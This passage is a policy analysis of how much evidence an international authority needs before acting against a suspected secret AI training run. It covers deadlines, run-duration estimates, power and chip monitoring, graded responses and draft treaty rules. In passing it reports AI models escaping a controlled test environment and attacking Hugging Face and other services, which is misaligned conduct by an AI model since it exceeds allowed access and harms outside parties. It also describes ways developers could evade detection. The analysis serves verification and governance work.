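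The second objective suits a medical trial in which every observation requires another patient. It would suit the authority poorly, because stopping a run in week 5 still averts all of M, and the objective doesn't count that benefit. The test Dubey and Huo recommend doesn't fully follow this objective, since it uses a constant threshold and can raise an alarm after the last observation.

A reward that fades gradually lies between the two objectives. Clerico and colleagues let the reward decay exponentially and found a simple rule that comes close to the best one. Under this rule, the gambler in their version of the test places larger bets against innocence to win sooner. These bets can be so large that the test may never detect a real violation, even with unlimited time. With the weekly signal used here, the bets become this large if the reward loses 63 percent of its value in less than about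 three weeks.

### Whether people lower their thresholds before a deadline

Experiments on people have tested the deadline effect mostly in decisions that take about a second. Participants watch a cloud of moving dots and say whether most are drifting left or right. Both errors are equally bad, so the static threshold is 50 percent. A participant who responds optimally should be willing to guess just before the deadline, so the accuracy of the slowest answers should fall towards chance.

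*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis, 2016) reports this pattern. In the first experiment, 21 participants did the task both without a time limit and with a limit of 1.4 seconds. The researchers paid them for correct answers, deducted money for wrong ones, and deducted ten times as much for missing the limit. With the limit, the median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy fell from 86.8 to 77.8 percent. Participants almost never answered late, although without a limit they took longer than 1.4 seconds on 39 percent of trials.

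A threshold that was lower but constant during each trial could also produce faster, less accurate answers. The slow answers help to distinguish this from a falling threshold. With the time limit, accuracy declined much more steeply as response times grew, and the researchers estimated that answers given right at the deadline were 50.4 percent accurate, no better than chance. Models with rising urgency, which has nearly the same effect as a falling threshold, also fitted the data better than models with a fixed threshold.

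The participants didn't follow the optimal policy closely, though. Murphy and colleagues calculated that the participants should have kept their thresholds nearly level at first and lowered them steeply near the deadline, but they seem to have lowered them at a roughly steady rate. Their accuracy at its peak was also lower than without a deadline, which suggests that they demanded less evidence from the beginning.

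An earlier experiment had a different result. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) analysed data from ten people who did a similar task with time limits of 0.8 and 1 second. In the last 50 milliseconds before the limit, their accuracy was still 78.4 percent with the shorter limit and 75.6 percent with the longer one. The researchers also measured how precisely each person could judge time. Frazier and Yu had predicted that people who judge time less precisely would lower their thresholds sooner, but the data showed no sign of this.

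Several features of the 2014 experiment made a falling threshold hard to detect. The task was easy, and few answers came close to the limit. Only four people gave enough answers in the last 50 milliseconds before the longer limit to count toward that figure. A late answer forfeited the reward but brought no fine, so participants had less to fear from the deadline than Murphy and colleagues' did. When Karşılar and colleagues simulated decision-makers with the best falling thresholds they could find, accuracy didn't drop all the way to 50 percent either. The high accuracy near the limit is evidence against a steep fall, but it doesn't show that the thresholds were fixed.

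Slower answers can be less accurate even when the threshold stays fixed. People's attention varies, so the signal is effectively weaker on some trials than on others, and the weak trials take longer and produce more mistakes. Karşılar and colleagues showed in simulations that this could explain the slight decline in accuracy they saw. Murphy and colleagues rejected this explanation for their own data, because enough weak trials to produce such a steep decline would also have made participants miss the deadline far more often than they did.

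Researchers also disagree about whether people lower their thresholds in ordinary decisions without an explicit deadline. When Boehm and colleagues wrote their review, models with fixed thresholds had explained response times and errors well for almost 40 years. They concluded that falling thresholds were still unproven, partly because many studies had not compared the two kinds of model or varied the rewards. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers found that some experiments supported fixed thresholds and others supported falling ones. Falling thresholds were more common when participants had practised extensively or had to wait for their rewards.

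*Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 22 people had three quarters of a second to choose between two pairs of pictures worth different amounts of money. The original researchers had used a model with fixed thresholds and concluded that people set lower thresholds for harder choices. A model in which thresholds could fall during each choice fitted the data much better and no longer supported that conclusion. If anything, it suggested that people set higher thresholds for harder choices.

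The original result probably arose because hard choices take longer. If everyone's threshold falls at the same rate, slower choices end at a lower threshold. A model that assumes a fixed threshold on each trial can fit this pattern only with a lower threshold for hard choices.

The reanalysis supports falling thresholds under a tight time limit, but its method was biased towards them. When Ritz and colleagues generated artificial data with fixed thresholds, their comparison still favoured falling ones, though only about a tenth as strongly as in the real data. The bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it is a good reason not to rely on a better statistical fit alone and to look also at direct evidence, such as the accuracy of answers given just before the deadline.

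These experiments are weak evidence of how an institution would behave. A participant makes hundreds of similar decisions, usually learns at once whether each was right, and has to choose one of two answers. An authority investigating a training run may face a single case, may never find out whether it was right, and can leave the site alone. Karşılar and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to adjust a threshold during a decision that lasts less than a second. A committee with five weeks has time to adjust its threshold, but its members may disagree about the evidence or fear being blamed for a mistake.

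Some older experiments come closer to the authority's situation. Participants bought pieces of information one at a time before choosing, knew the maximum number they could buy, and paid more for each piece than for the last. The best policy was to settle for weaker evidence as they bought more pieces, and according to Boehm and colleagues, people broadly did so. But both the limit and the rising price should lower the threshold, so the results can't show how much of the change was due to the limit alone.

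## Estimating when a suspected training run will finish

All the hazards so far were invented. A real authority would have to work them out, starting from how long the run should take. If a run needs a fixed number of operations and its chips perform them at a steady rate, then

duration = total operations / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It stays below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

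Take a run of 10^26 operations on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an H100:

| Chips | Utilisation | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 50% | 77 days |
| 20,000 | 40% | 145 days |
| 15,000 | 30% | 257 days |

None of these guesses is extreme, but the errors multiply, so the longest duration is more than three times the shortest.

Utilisation is easy to overlook. The 160-chip cluster described at the start needed ten weeks to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that requires nearly full utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster would take 26 weeks, or 13 with lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's peak speed.

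The largest clusters are much faster. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the speed and 40 percent utilisation assumed here, 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. In contrast, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. At equal utilisation, a run that takes ten days on Colossus 2 would take about 143 days at Horinger.

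### How long developers train

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training, examined 38 large language models and found that the training time of frontier systems has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, though Epoch's 90 percent interval is August 2025 to September 2029.

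The nine-month limit comes from the benefits of starting later. In Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, a developer has a fixed budget and a date by which the model must be ready. Waiting gives the developer better chips but leaves less time to use them. If the operations a dollar can buy grow at a rate g, a run of length L that ends on the given date performs a total proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

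This is largest when L = 1/g. With hardware improving at a rate of 0.281 per year, the best length is about 3.6 years. But a developer who waits also gets better algorithms, so their rate of improvement has to be added to g. Epoch's newer estimates are that hardware improves 1.35-fold per year and algorithms threefold. These correspond to rates of 0.30 and 1.10, which sum to 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

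The slowest run in the table takes 8.4 months, so it just fits. But a developer in breach of an agreement may not follow this logic. It would have a reason to finish sooner if it expected to be discovered, and it would lose less by training for longer if it couldn't buy better chips. With no hardware improvement, the same formula gives about 11 months.

Hardware faults can also delay the finish. Each training step can finish only when the slowest chip does, so one bad component slows the whole run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite measurements in which overheating chips and congested network links cut speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Over several months, brief faults like these mostly average out, but a slow component that stays in place keeps slowing the run. If it reduces utilisation by a tenth, the 145-day run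 takes 161 days.

The formula works best for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, because developers usually decide in advance how much text to use. The next stage, post-training, increasingly consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This stage has no natural end, because the developer can continue for as long as the model keeps improving. The developer may therefore not have decided yet what the "total operations" in the formula will be.

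Developers can also interrupt a run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its frontier training after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. Those runs were for "future versions of Astra", and OpenAI released Astra a few days after the restart. By 17 November, Epoch had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. An authority that treated the first release as the end of training would have missed the training that continued afterwards.

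### From a duration to weekly hazards

To calculate hazards, the authority needs a probability for each possible duration. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice because the errors in the formula multiply. Suppose the median is 145 days, with about a one-in-ten chance that the run takes less than 77 days and about the same chance that it takes more than 257.

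The start date is uncertain too. Suppose chip deliveries show that a run can't have begun more than 16 weeks ago, other evidence suggests that any run had begun by 8 weeks ago, and all dates in between are equally likely. There is then a 13 or 14 percent chance that a real run has already finished. For one that hasn't, the hazards are:

| Weeks from now | Hazard for the coming week | Chance that a run live today is still going |
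|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 82% |
| 8 | 7.6% | 62% |
| 12 | 8.5% | 44% |
| 16 | 9.0% | 31% |
| 28 | 9.4% | 10% |
| 44 | 9.0% | 2% |

The hazard roughly doubles over the first three months and then barely changes. After about 28 weeks it starts to fall slowly, so the condition that keeps the live-run threshold from rising no longer holds. Few real runs would still be going by then.

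Hazards this flat produce a nearly flat threshold. With F = 1, M = 4 and the earlier continuous stream of evidence, the live-run threshold is 70 percent for a constant hazard of 4.1 percent and 54 percent for a constant hazard of 9.4 percent. If the hazard varies between those values, the threshold stays roughly between 54 and 70 percent, so it falls by at most about 16 points over more than six months. In the earlier example with an uncertain finish date, it fell from 48.8 to 20 percent in five weeks.

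That steep fall requires much better knowledge of the schedule. Suppose the authority knew the exact start date and could estimate the duration with a standard error of 10 percent, or about two weeks. The hazards for the last four weeks before the expected finish and the first week after it would be 4, 10, 18, 28 and 36 percent. These are close to the 5, 5, 10, 20 and 35 percent in the earlier example, so that example describes an unusually well-informed authority.

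That accuracy would be hard to reach from the formula alone. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a total error of 10 percent, the authority would have to know the planned operations, the number of chips and the utilisation to within about 6 percent each. If the errors were 30, 20 and 25 percent, the total would be 44 percent, and an exact chip count would reduce it only to 39 percent. An official who wants to act on weaker evidence because a run is "nearly finished" should therefore have more specific evidence of that than a calculation from chip numbers.

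### What counts as finished

A run can break a compute limit long before it finishes. On the 145-day schedule, a run of 10^26 operations passes the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 after a day and a half. The draft has a separate limit of 10^23 for post-training. Other proposals listed in Koopmanschap and Barten would set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27. These limits determine when a violation occurs, but M depends on what the developer can do with the model, and when.

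During a run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of how useful a checkpoint is. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model stopped after half its planned operations is about as good as one trained in full with algorithms seven and a half months out of date. Stopping after nine tenths of the operations is equivalent to using algorithms five weeks out of date.

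This comparison slightly overstates a checkpoint's ability because it treats a half-finished run as equal to a completed run of half the size. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model near the end of pretraining, and the model often improves noticeably in that phase. But a developer who fears an interruption can run this phase early from a checkpoint. The last weeks of pretraining therefore probably add only a small part of the model's final ability.

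Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and carries out long tasks. A model that has only been pretrained is much less useful to most developers, and probably less dangerous. This is a reason to treat the loss as small during pretraining. But once post-training is under way, a model can become dangerous well before its developer considers it finished.

For example, OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have them. During one evaluation, the model found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities and used them in an attack. The evaluation was harmless, but an unscrupulous developer could have used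 the same ability on real targets.

In the Hugging Face incident, testing itself caused the damage. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Both cases show that the release date is too late to use as the deadline, though neither shows how useful an early pretraining checkpoint would be.

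Some of the harm could also come well after training ends. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a violator that at first uses its model only internally, for example for AI research, which could delay the wider effects on society. If the authority could still seize the model during that time, its deadline for acting would fall after the end of training.

Whether the loss comes all at once or builds up depends partly on the intervention. A capable checkpoint does no damage until someone uses it, so if the authority can secure every copy, stopping a run that is 90 percent complete averts nearly all of M, and the model with a single loss at the end is a good approximation. If the authority can only cut the power, the developer keeps the checkpoint and may resume elsewhere. Stopping the run then averts less harm the later it happens, which raises later thresholds.

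If pretraining happens at one site and inspectors can seize the storage, it is better to assume that the whole loss occurs when the run finishes. That assumption becomes poor once the developer copies checkpoints to other sites, uses the model internally or starts long reinforcement-learning runs. A suspected run might change from the first case to the second, so the authority should look for signs of that change as well as signs that the run is finishing.

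### Outside evidence about the date

Power use offers the most direct evidence of a run's progress. In each training step, the chips compute intensively and then exchange their results, which takes less power, so the site's power use rises and falls about once per second. Kimpson and his co-authors simulated an electricity meter that took readings at least twice per second. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

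The authority could date the start of the run from the first appearance of the rhythm, count the cycles to find how many steps the run had completed, and see from a slower rhythm that the run had slowed down. But it couldn't tell from the rhythm how many steps the developer planned. In the simulation, fine-tuning, a form of post-training, has a slower rhythm than pretraining and deeper dips in power, so a change in the pattern might show that pretraining was over. However, the two ranges of speeds overlap, and the simulation doesn't include reinforcement learning, which probably has a different pattern again because the model spends much of its time generating answers.

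These results come entirely from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other periodic computing can also set off the detector. In the simulation, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 96, which makes it stronger evidence than five of the running example's positive weekly signals combined. If one innocent site in 20 ran another program with a similar periodic pattern, the ratio would fall to about 16. Repeating the measurement would not help much, because the same program would probably set off the detector each time.

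A sensor closer to the chips can record more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power use of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, ten million times per second. They distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy using five-second recordings. Inspectors could use this method inside a data centre to tell whether training was still going on, but not at a site they can't enter.

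Large runs also cause sudden swings in power use when they start and when all the chips pause to save a checkpoint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that these swings reached tens of megawatts for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The start of a run that size would be hard to miss in detailed records from the electricity supplier. Ordinary consumption records are much less useful for working out a run's schedule. The 20,000-chip cluster would draw about 20 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. These sites also use power steadily day and night.

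Chip deliveries help the authority estimate a cluster's speed and the earliest date a run could have begun. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect many of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, about 50 times as many as the example's cluster needs.

Trade records can be just as unclear. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 100,000 chips, but the records don't show which data centre received them or when it switched them on. Satellite images can help check independently when a building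 was completed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them for this supporting role because public listings of data centres vary in accuracy.

Of these sources, only staff reports could reveal the planned number of operations or a decision to extend the run. The draft treaty provides for whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, though according to its notes, international interviews would mainly be spot checks on domestic ones. An engineer who has seen the schedule could narrow the estimate of the finish date more than any meter reading could. But the engineer may be mistaken or lying, and a pause or change of plan can make an accurate report out of date within days. Smaller sites also have fewer people who could come forward.

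Power readings can show when a run began and whether it is still going, deliveries give an upper limit on its speed, and staff may know its planned size. An authority with only one of these sources would usually have something close to the flat hazards in the table.

### Two possible sizes

Suppose the authority knows that the cluster has 20,000 chips and runs at 40 percent utilisation, but not whether the developer plans 5 × 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The smaller run would take 72 days and the larger 145. If the two are equally likely and each duration has a standard error of 10 percent, the hazard rises to 22 percent in week 11, falls below 1 percent in weeks 15 and 16, and reaches 30 percent in week 21.

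The threshold should then fall, rise and fall again, as it did with the two possible clusters. If the training rhythm continues in week 15, the smaller run is almost ruled out, unless the developer has moved on to post-training. With the much larger uncertainty of the lognormal estimate, the two peaks would merge, and the authority would have little reason to change its threshold between them.

### When the expected date passes

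A run that continues past its expected finish date is probably larger or slower than the authority thought, so an authority that can see training continuing should not assume that it is about to end. With the lognormal estimate and a known start date, a run still going at its median finish date has an even chance of lasting nearly eight more weeks. If it lasts that long, it has an even chance of lasting another seven, and if it lasts those seven, an even chance of seven more.

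If the authority can't see whether training is continuing, it has to consider that the run may have finished unnoticed or may never have existed. Suppose the probability of a violation was 50 percent at the start, half of all real runs finish by the expected date, and the authority notices half of those finishes. If it has noticed nothing by then and has no other evidence, the probability is 29 percent that a run is still going, 14 percent that one finished unnoticed, and 57 percent that there never was one.

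A sudden drop in power use could mean that the run has finished or that the developer has paused it, as OpenAI did for two weeks to improve security. An authority that closed its investigation at that point could miss the restart.

### Developers who change the schedule

A developer can finish a run sooner by adding chips. With 72 days left in the 145-day run, another 10,000 chips at the same utilisation would cut the remaining time to 48 days, and the authority would receive three fewer weekly signals. Epoch believes that developers can add chips mid-run with enough engineering effort, so a new delivery of chips should change the authority's estimate of the finish date as well as its suspicion that a run exists.

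The developer could instead use fewer chips and take longer. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. At 40 percent utilisation, they would need 289 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. Such a run would be harder to find, but the authority would have more time to look. The developer could avoid this delay by spreading the work over several small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that progress in decentralised training makes inspections of suspected sites less effective. An authority that had found only one of the clusters would overestimate the time left.

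A developer who knew that the threshold depends on the finish date would also have a reason to mislead the authority about that date, for example by having an employee report a false, later one. The authority should therefore check any report of a distant finish against the power readings and chip deliveries before waiting because of it.

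## Matching responses to levels of evidence

So far the authority has had only one way to intervene, which does 1 unit of damage if there is no run and averts all 4 units of harm if there is one. A real authority could choose from several responses, from asking to inspect the data centre to bombing it. Each does a different amount of damage at an innocent site and averts a different share of the harm from a real run, so each has its own static threshold. A response that does c units of damage at an innocent site and averts a units of harm from a real run is better than doing nothing when the probability of a run is above c/(c + a).

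The numbers below are invented:

| Response | Loss if mistaken | Harm averted if there is a run | Better than doing nothing | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 0.1 | 1.6 | above 5.9% | 5.9% to 20% |
| Supervised temporary halt | 0.5 | 3.2 | above 13.5% | 20% to 94.9% |
| Sanctions | 1 | 1 | above 50% | never |
| Force | 8 | 3.6 | above 69.0% | above 94.9% |

In this illustration, an inspection averts some harm because some developers would abandon a run once inspectors arrived. During a halt, the chips stand idle while inspectors watch. Sanctions avert little because the developer may finish the run anyway. Force averts slightly less than the full 4 units because a copy of the model may survive elsewhere.

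Beating "do nothing" isn't enough to make a response the right one. At 80 percent, force reduces the expected loss by 1.28, but a halt reduces it by 2.46. To choose between a milder response and a harsher one, the authority has to compare what the harsher one adds:

threshold odds for the harsher response = extra loss if mistaken / extra harm averted

Going from a halt to force adds 7.5 units of loss at an innocent site and averts only 0.4 more units of harm from a real run. To justify force, the odds that the run is real must therefore be at least 18.75 to 1, a probability of 94.9 percent. Sanctions are never the best choice here, because inspections and halts both avert more harm and do less damage.

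That changes if the state hosting the data centre refuses to let anyone in. With only sanctions and force left, sanctions are the better choice at probabilities from 50 to 72.9 percent, and force is better above that. The refusal is also evidence of guilt, though an innocent site may refuse too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty mentioned earlier, notes that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. If guilty sites refused three times as often as innocent ones, a refusal would raise a probability of 30 percent to 56.3 percent, which in this illustration would justify sanctions but not force.

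### Inspecting before deciding

The table leaves out the evidence that an inspection produces. Suppose inspectors find signs of a run at 90 percent of guilty sites and, by mistake, at 10 percent of innocent ones. To isolate the value of this evidence, suppose also that the visit itself prevents no harm.

If a site is innocent, an authority that halts work there at once loses 0.5 units. Inspecting first, and halting only if the inspectors find something, loses 0.15 on average, which is 0.1 for the inspection and 0.05 for the one-in-ten chance of an unjustified halt. If there is a run, halting at once averts 3.2 units, while inspecting first averts 2.88 on average because the inspectors miss one run in ten. Inspecting first is better than both halting at once and doing nothing when the probability of a run is between 5.0 and 52.2 percent.

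This works only if there is time for both steps. Once there is time for only one, the authority faces the choice in the table, where a halt is better than an inspection at 20 percent or above. At 40 percent, for example, the authority should inspect first if it has time for both steps, and otherwise halt immediately.

### The effective deadline

A response must take effect before the run finishes, so its effective deadline is the expected finish date minus the time needed to decide on the response and carry it out.

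Suppose the original intervention takes three weeks and the run is certain to finish just after week 5. The authority must then order the intervention by week 2. The thresholds in weeks 0, 1 and 2 are 57.6, 36.8 and 20 percent, the same as for an immediate intervention in weeks 3, 4 and 5. The threshold therefore reaches its floor three weeks before the run finishes. From week 3 on, the intervention would come too late, so even proof would not justify ordering it.

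An authority that starts at 10 percent would then act only if its first two signals were both positive. It would stop 49 percent of real runs, compared with 84 percent if it could act immediately, and its expected loss would rise from 0.212 to 0.285. Preparations that let it act at once, such as training inspectors and agreeing on access in advance, would therefore be worth up to 0.073, the difference between the two losses.

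Being able to cancel an order would help just as much. If cancelling had no drawbacks, the authority could order the intervention in week 2, keep watching, and cancel it in week 5 if the evidence had weakened. Its final decision would then use all five signals. In practice, an order may start to do damage before it takes full effect, and officials may be reluctant to admit that they no longer think it is justified.

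When the finish date is uncertain, so is the effective deadline. With the earlier hazards of 5, 5, 10, 20 and 35 percent, a three-week intervention would arrive in time for 81 percent of the real runs still going if ordered in week 0, 68 percent if ordered in week 1 and 47 percent if ordered in week 2. If the authority had to make its final decision in one of those weeks, its threshold would be 23.5, 26.8 or 34.8 percent, respectively. A slow response therefore needs stronger evidence the later the authority orders it.

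Different responses also have different effective deadlines. Suppose that a halt takes one week to arrange, sanctions take three weeks to work, and force works immediately. With a certain finish date and free monitoring, these are the thresholds for each response if it were the only one available:

| Week | Halt | Sanctions | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 98.5% |
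| 2 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 96.6% |
| 3 | 26.7% | too late | 92.4% |
| 4 | 13.5% | too late | 83.8% |
| 5 | too late | too late | 69.0% |

In week 4, an authority that is 40 percent confident in its suspicion and has no time to inspect first should order a halt, which reduces its expected loss by 0.98. In week 5, force is the only response left. Using it at 40 percent confidence would increase the expected loss by 3.36, so the authority should do nothing. The confidence needed to justify any response rises from well below 40 percent to 69 percent in a week because the milder responses are no longer available.

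The threshold for using force falls from 94.9 percent to 69 percent in week 5, the last week, because a halt is no longer possible and the only alternative is doing nothing. An official could fairly argue that the lack of time has made force easier to justify, but not that it justifies force at 40 percent.

### How often the authority would be wrong

If probabilities are well calibrated, suspicions rated at 20 percent turn out to be true 20 percent of the time, so four in five interventions made at exactly 20 percent, the original static threshold, are mistaken.

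Many interventions would happen at higher probabilities, so the overall record would be somewhat better. In the original example with a known finish date, 1,000 suspicions that start at 10 percent would include 100 real runs. The authority would stop 84 of them and intervene at 147 innocent sites, so about 64 percent of its interventions would be mistaken.

For the other responses, the share of mistakes is lower when a mistake does more damage. If inspections were made when the probability of guilt was exactly 5.9 percent, 16 in 17 would be at innocent sites, which may be tolerable for a short visit. If attacks were made at exactly 69 percent, three in ten would hit an innocent data centre.

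An authority with such a record might not keep its powers for long. After a dozen fruitless interventions, governments might refuse to cooperate or leave the agreement, and a real run could then go unchecked. These effects belong in F, the loss from each false alarm. If they doubled F, the static threshold would rise from 20 to 33.3 percent, and two in three interventions at exactly that level would be mistaken. An authority that counts only the damage to a single data centre in F will therefore intervene too readily.

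### Errors in the odds

All of these figures depend on the authority's probabilities being right, and an error in the prior carries through every later calculation.

Suppose the authority starts with a prior of 10 percent when it should have started with 2 percent. Its odds are then 5.4 times too high, the same error as ignoring two negative signals. After one positive signal, it puts the probability at 20.6 percent, which is enough for it to intervene in the last week. The correct figure is 4.5 percent, so 21 in 22 of these interventions would be mistaken, rather than the roughly four in five the authority expects. Starting from the correct prior, it would need three positive signals to reach 20.6 percent.

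An authority could easily start with a prior this wrong. Nobody knows how common secret training runs are. The authority may also set its starting probability at 10 percent because of a tip-off, then count the same tip-off as its first positive signal. More evidence would eventually correct the mistake, but an authority close to its deadline may not receive any.

Counting one source twice has a similar effect. Two independent positive reports raise the probability from 10 percent to 37.7 percent. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 20.6 percent. In week 4 of the original example, where the threshold is 36.8 percent, this error would lead the authority to intervene when it should wait for the last signal.

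The error grows with each repetition. If four intelligence services passed on the same informant's story and the authority treated their reports as independent, it would estimate a probability of 76.7 percent from evidence that supports only 20.6 percent. That estimate would exceed the static threshold for force in the invented table.

Partial dependence is more common and harder to spot. If the second report is equally likely to be a copy of the first or independent of it, it multiplies the odds by 1.31 instead of 2.33, and the two reports together give a probability of 25.3 percent. The authority therefore needs to know where each report came from as well as what it contains. For a harsh response, it could also check whether the decision would stay the same if any single source were removed.

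### What proposals for AI agreements say

No current proposal for an AI agreement appears to vary the strength of evidence required for a response with the time left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, has drafted the treaty with the most detailed rules on responses. It allows challenge inspections of suspected sites if there is "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The country concerned must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

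Challenge inspections are limited to 20 per country per year. If each of the 20 inspected sites had exactly a 5.9 percent probability of hosting a real run, the inspections would reach about one real run on average. An authority with more than 20 suspicious sites would have to save its inspections for the strongest cases, which would raise the threshold above the static one.

For disputes between governments, the draft treaty sets a faster schedule than the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which it is modeled. The accused state must reply within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, compared with ten days under the convention. If that fails, the treaty's Executive Council can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The hope, according to the draft's notes, is that this is quick enough for governments to wait for a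 ruling before acting alone, but the draft sets no time limit for the ruling. An inspection requested only after the clarification period would start about six days after the complaint at best, so the complaint would have to be made about a week before the run finished.

Force requires "credible evidence" that someone is violating the agreement in pursuit of superintelligence, or is about to. The evidence need not cover the developer's motives because, under the draft, any unauthorised run above the limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Governments must normally try measures such as sanctions first, but they may skip these in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", where the standard of evidence stays the same. Skipping steps makes sense if milder measures could no longer work in time, which is also why force became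 easier to justify in week 5 of the example.

The draft uses almost the same words, "credible information" and "credible evidence", for an inspection and an attack, and defines neither term, although the thresholds in the invented table are 5.9 percent for an inspection and 69 percent for an attack. Its approval rules also make an inspection harder to start than an attack. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A government can use force without prior approval, and the council reviews the action afterwards. If China vetoed an inspection in week 3, the United States could still lawfully attack in week 5, without the evidence that the inspection would have produced.

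Recent reports on verification deal mostly with how to obtain evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task into checking what declared chips are doing and checking that there are no undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish an agreement's rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical means of enforcement, and examine only the last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also surveys verification methods. Better evidence would help under any threshold, but these methods don't determine how much is enough.

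*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) matches responses to findings, although it covers AI incidents rather than treaty breaches. It sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that warrant an alert and those that need no international response. Some events, such as the theft of a model or its developer losing control of it, lead straight to escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm. This is consistent with a low threshold for mild responses to severe dangers. But somebody still has to decide how sure they must be that a theft happened before escalating.

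*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the US and China would pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. Computing capacity would keep growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed development, the less time it would need to reach the level at which the frontier had been paused. In the paper's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed a year later and 5.7 months after two years.

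Gan subtracts the time the other country needs to restart its own programme to get an effective deadline for discovering the breach. A rule allowing a year for detection would be adequate at the start of the pause. A year later, a discovery that took ten months would satisfy the rule but come too late. The paper therefore calls for a response standard that depends on the date, or for other changes such as an earlier restart.

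The deadline for detecting a breach varies in this model, but every finding is true by assumption, so countries never have to decide how much evidence to require. A shorter deadline requires more monitoring instead. To deter cheating, the monitoring system must be able to produce 0.032 findings a month at the start of the pause and 0.067 after two years, which is more than either country would be willing to pay for. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, 68 percent of secret attempts would still go undetected until it was too late. If findings could be false, more monitoring would produce more false alarms, and the shorter deadline would leave less time to check them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the commentator Friedman makes the related objection that the parties to Plan A would still have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies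 that settle disputes.

A government might also act outside any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang warn that one state's pursuit of dominance through AI could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes", by sabotage or by attacking data centres. They call the resulting deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to disable any project that threatened them.

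The closing window explains why a rival would stop waiting for more evidence, but it doesn't lower the static threshold. Fear of greater harm could lower it. If the rival thought a finished run would be ten times as harmful as the invented table assumes, force would avert 36 units of harm instead of 3.6, and the static threshold for force would fall from 69 to 18.2 percent. More than four in five attacks made at exactly that probability would be mistaken. A country that relied on this kind of deterrence would therefore have a strong interest in letting its rivals see that its data centres were innocent.

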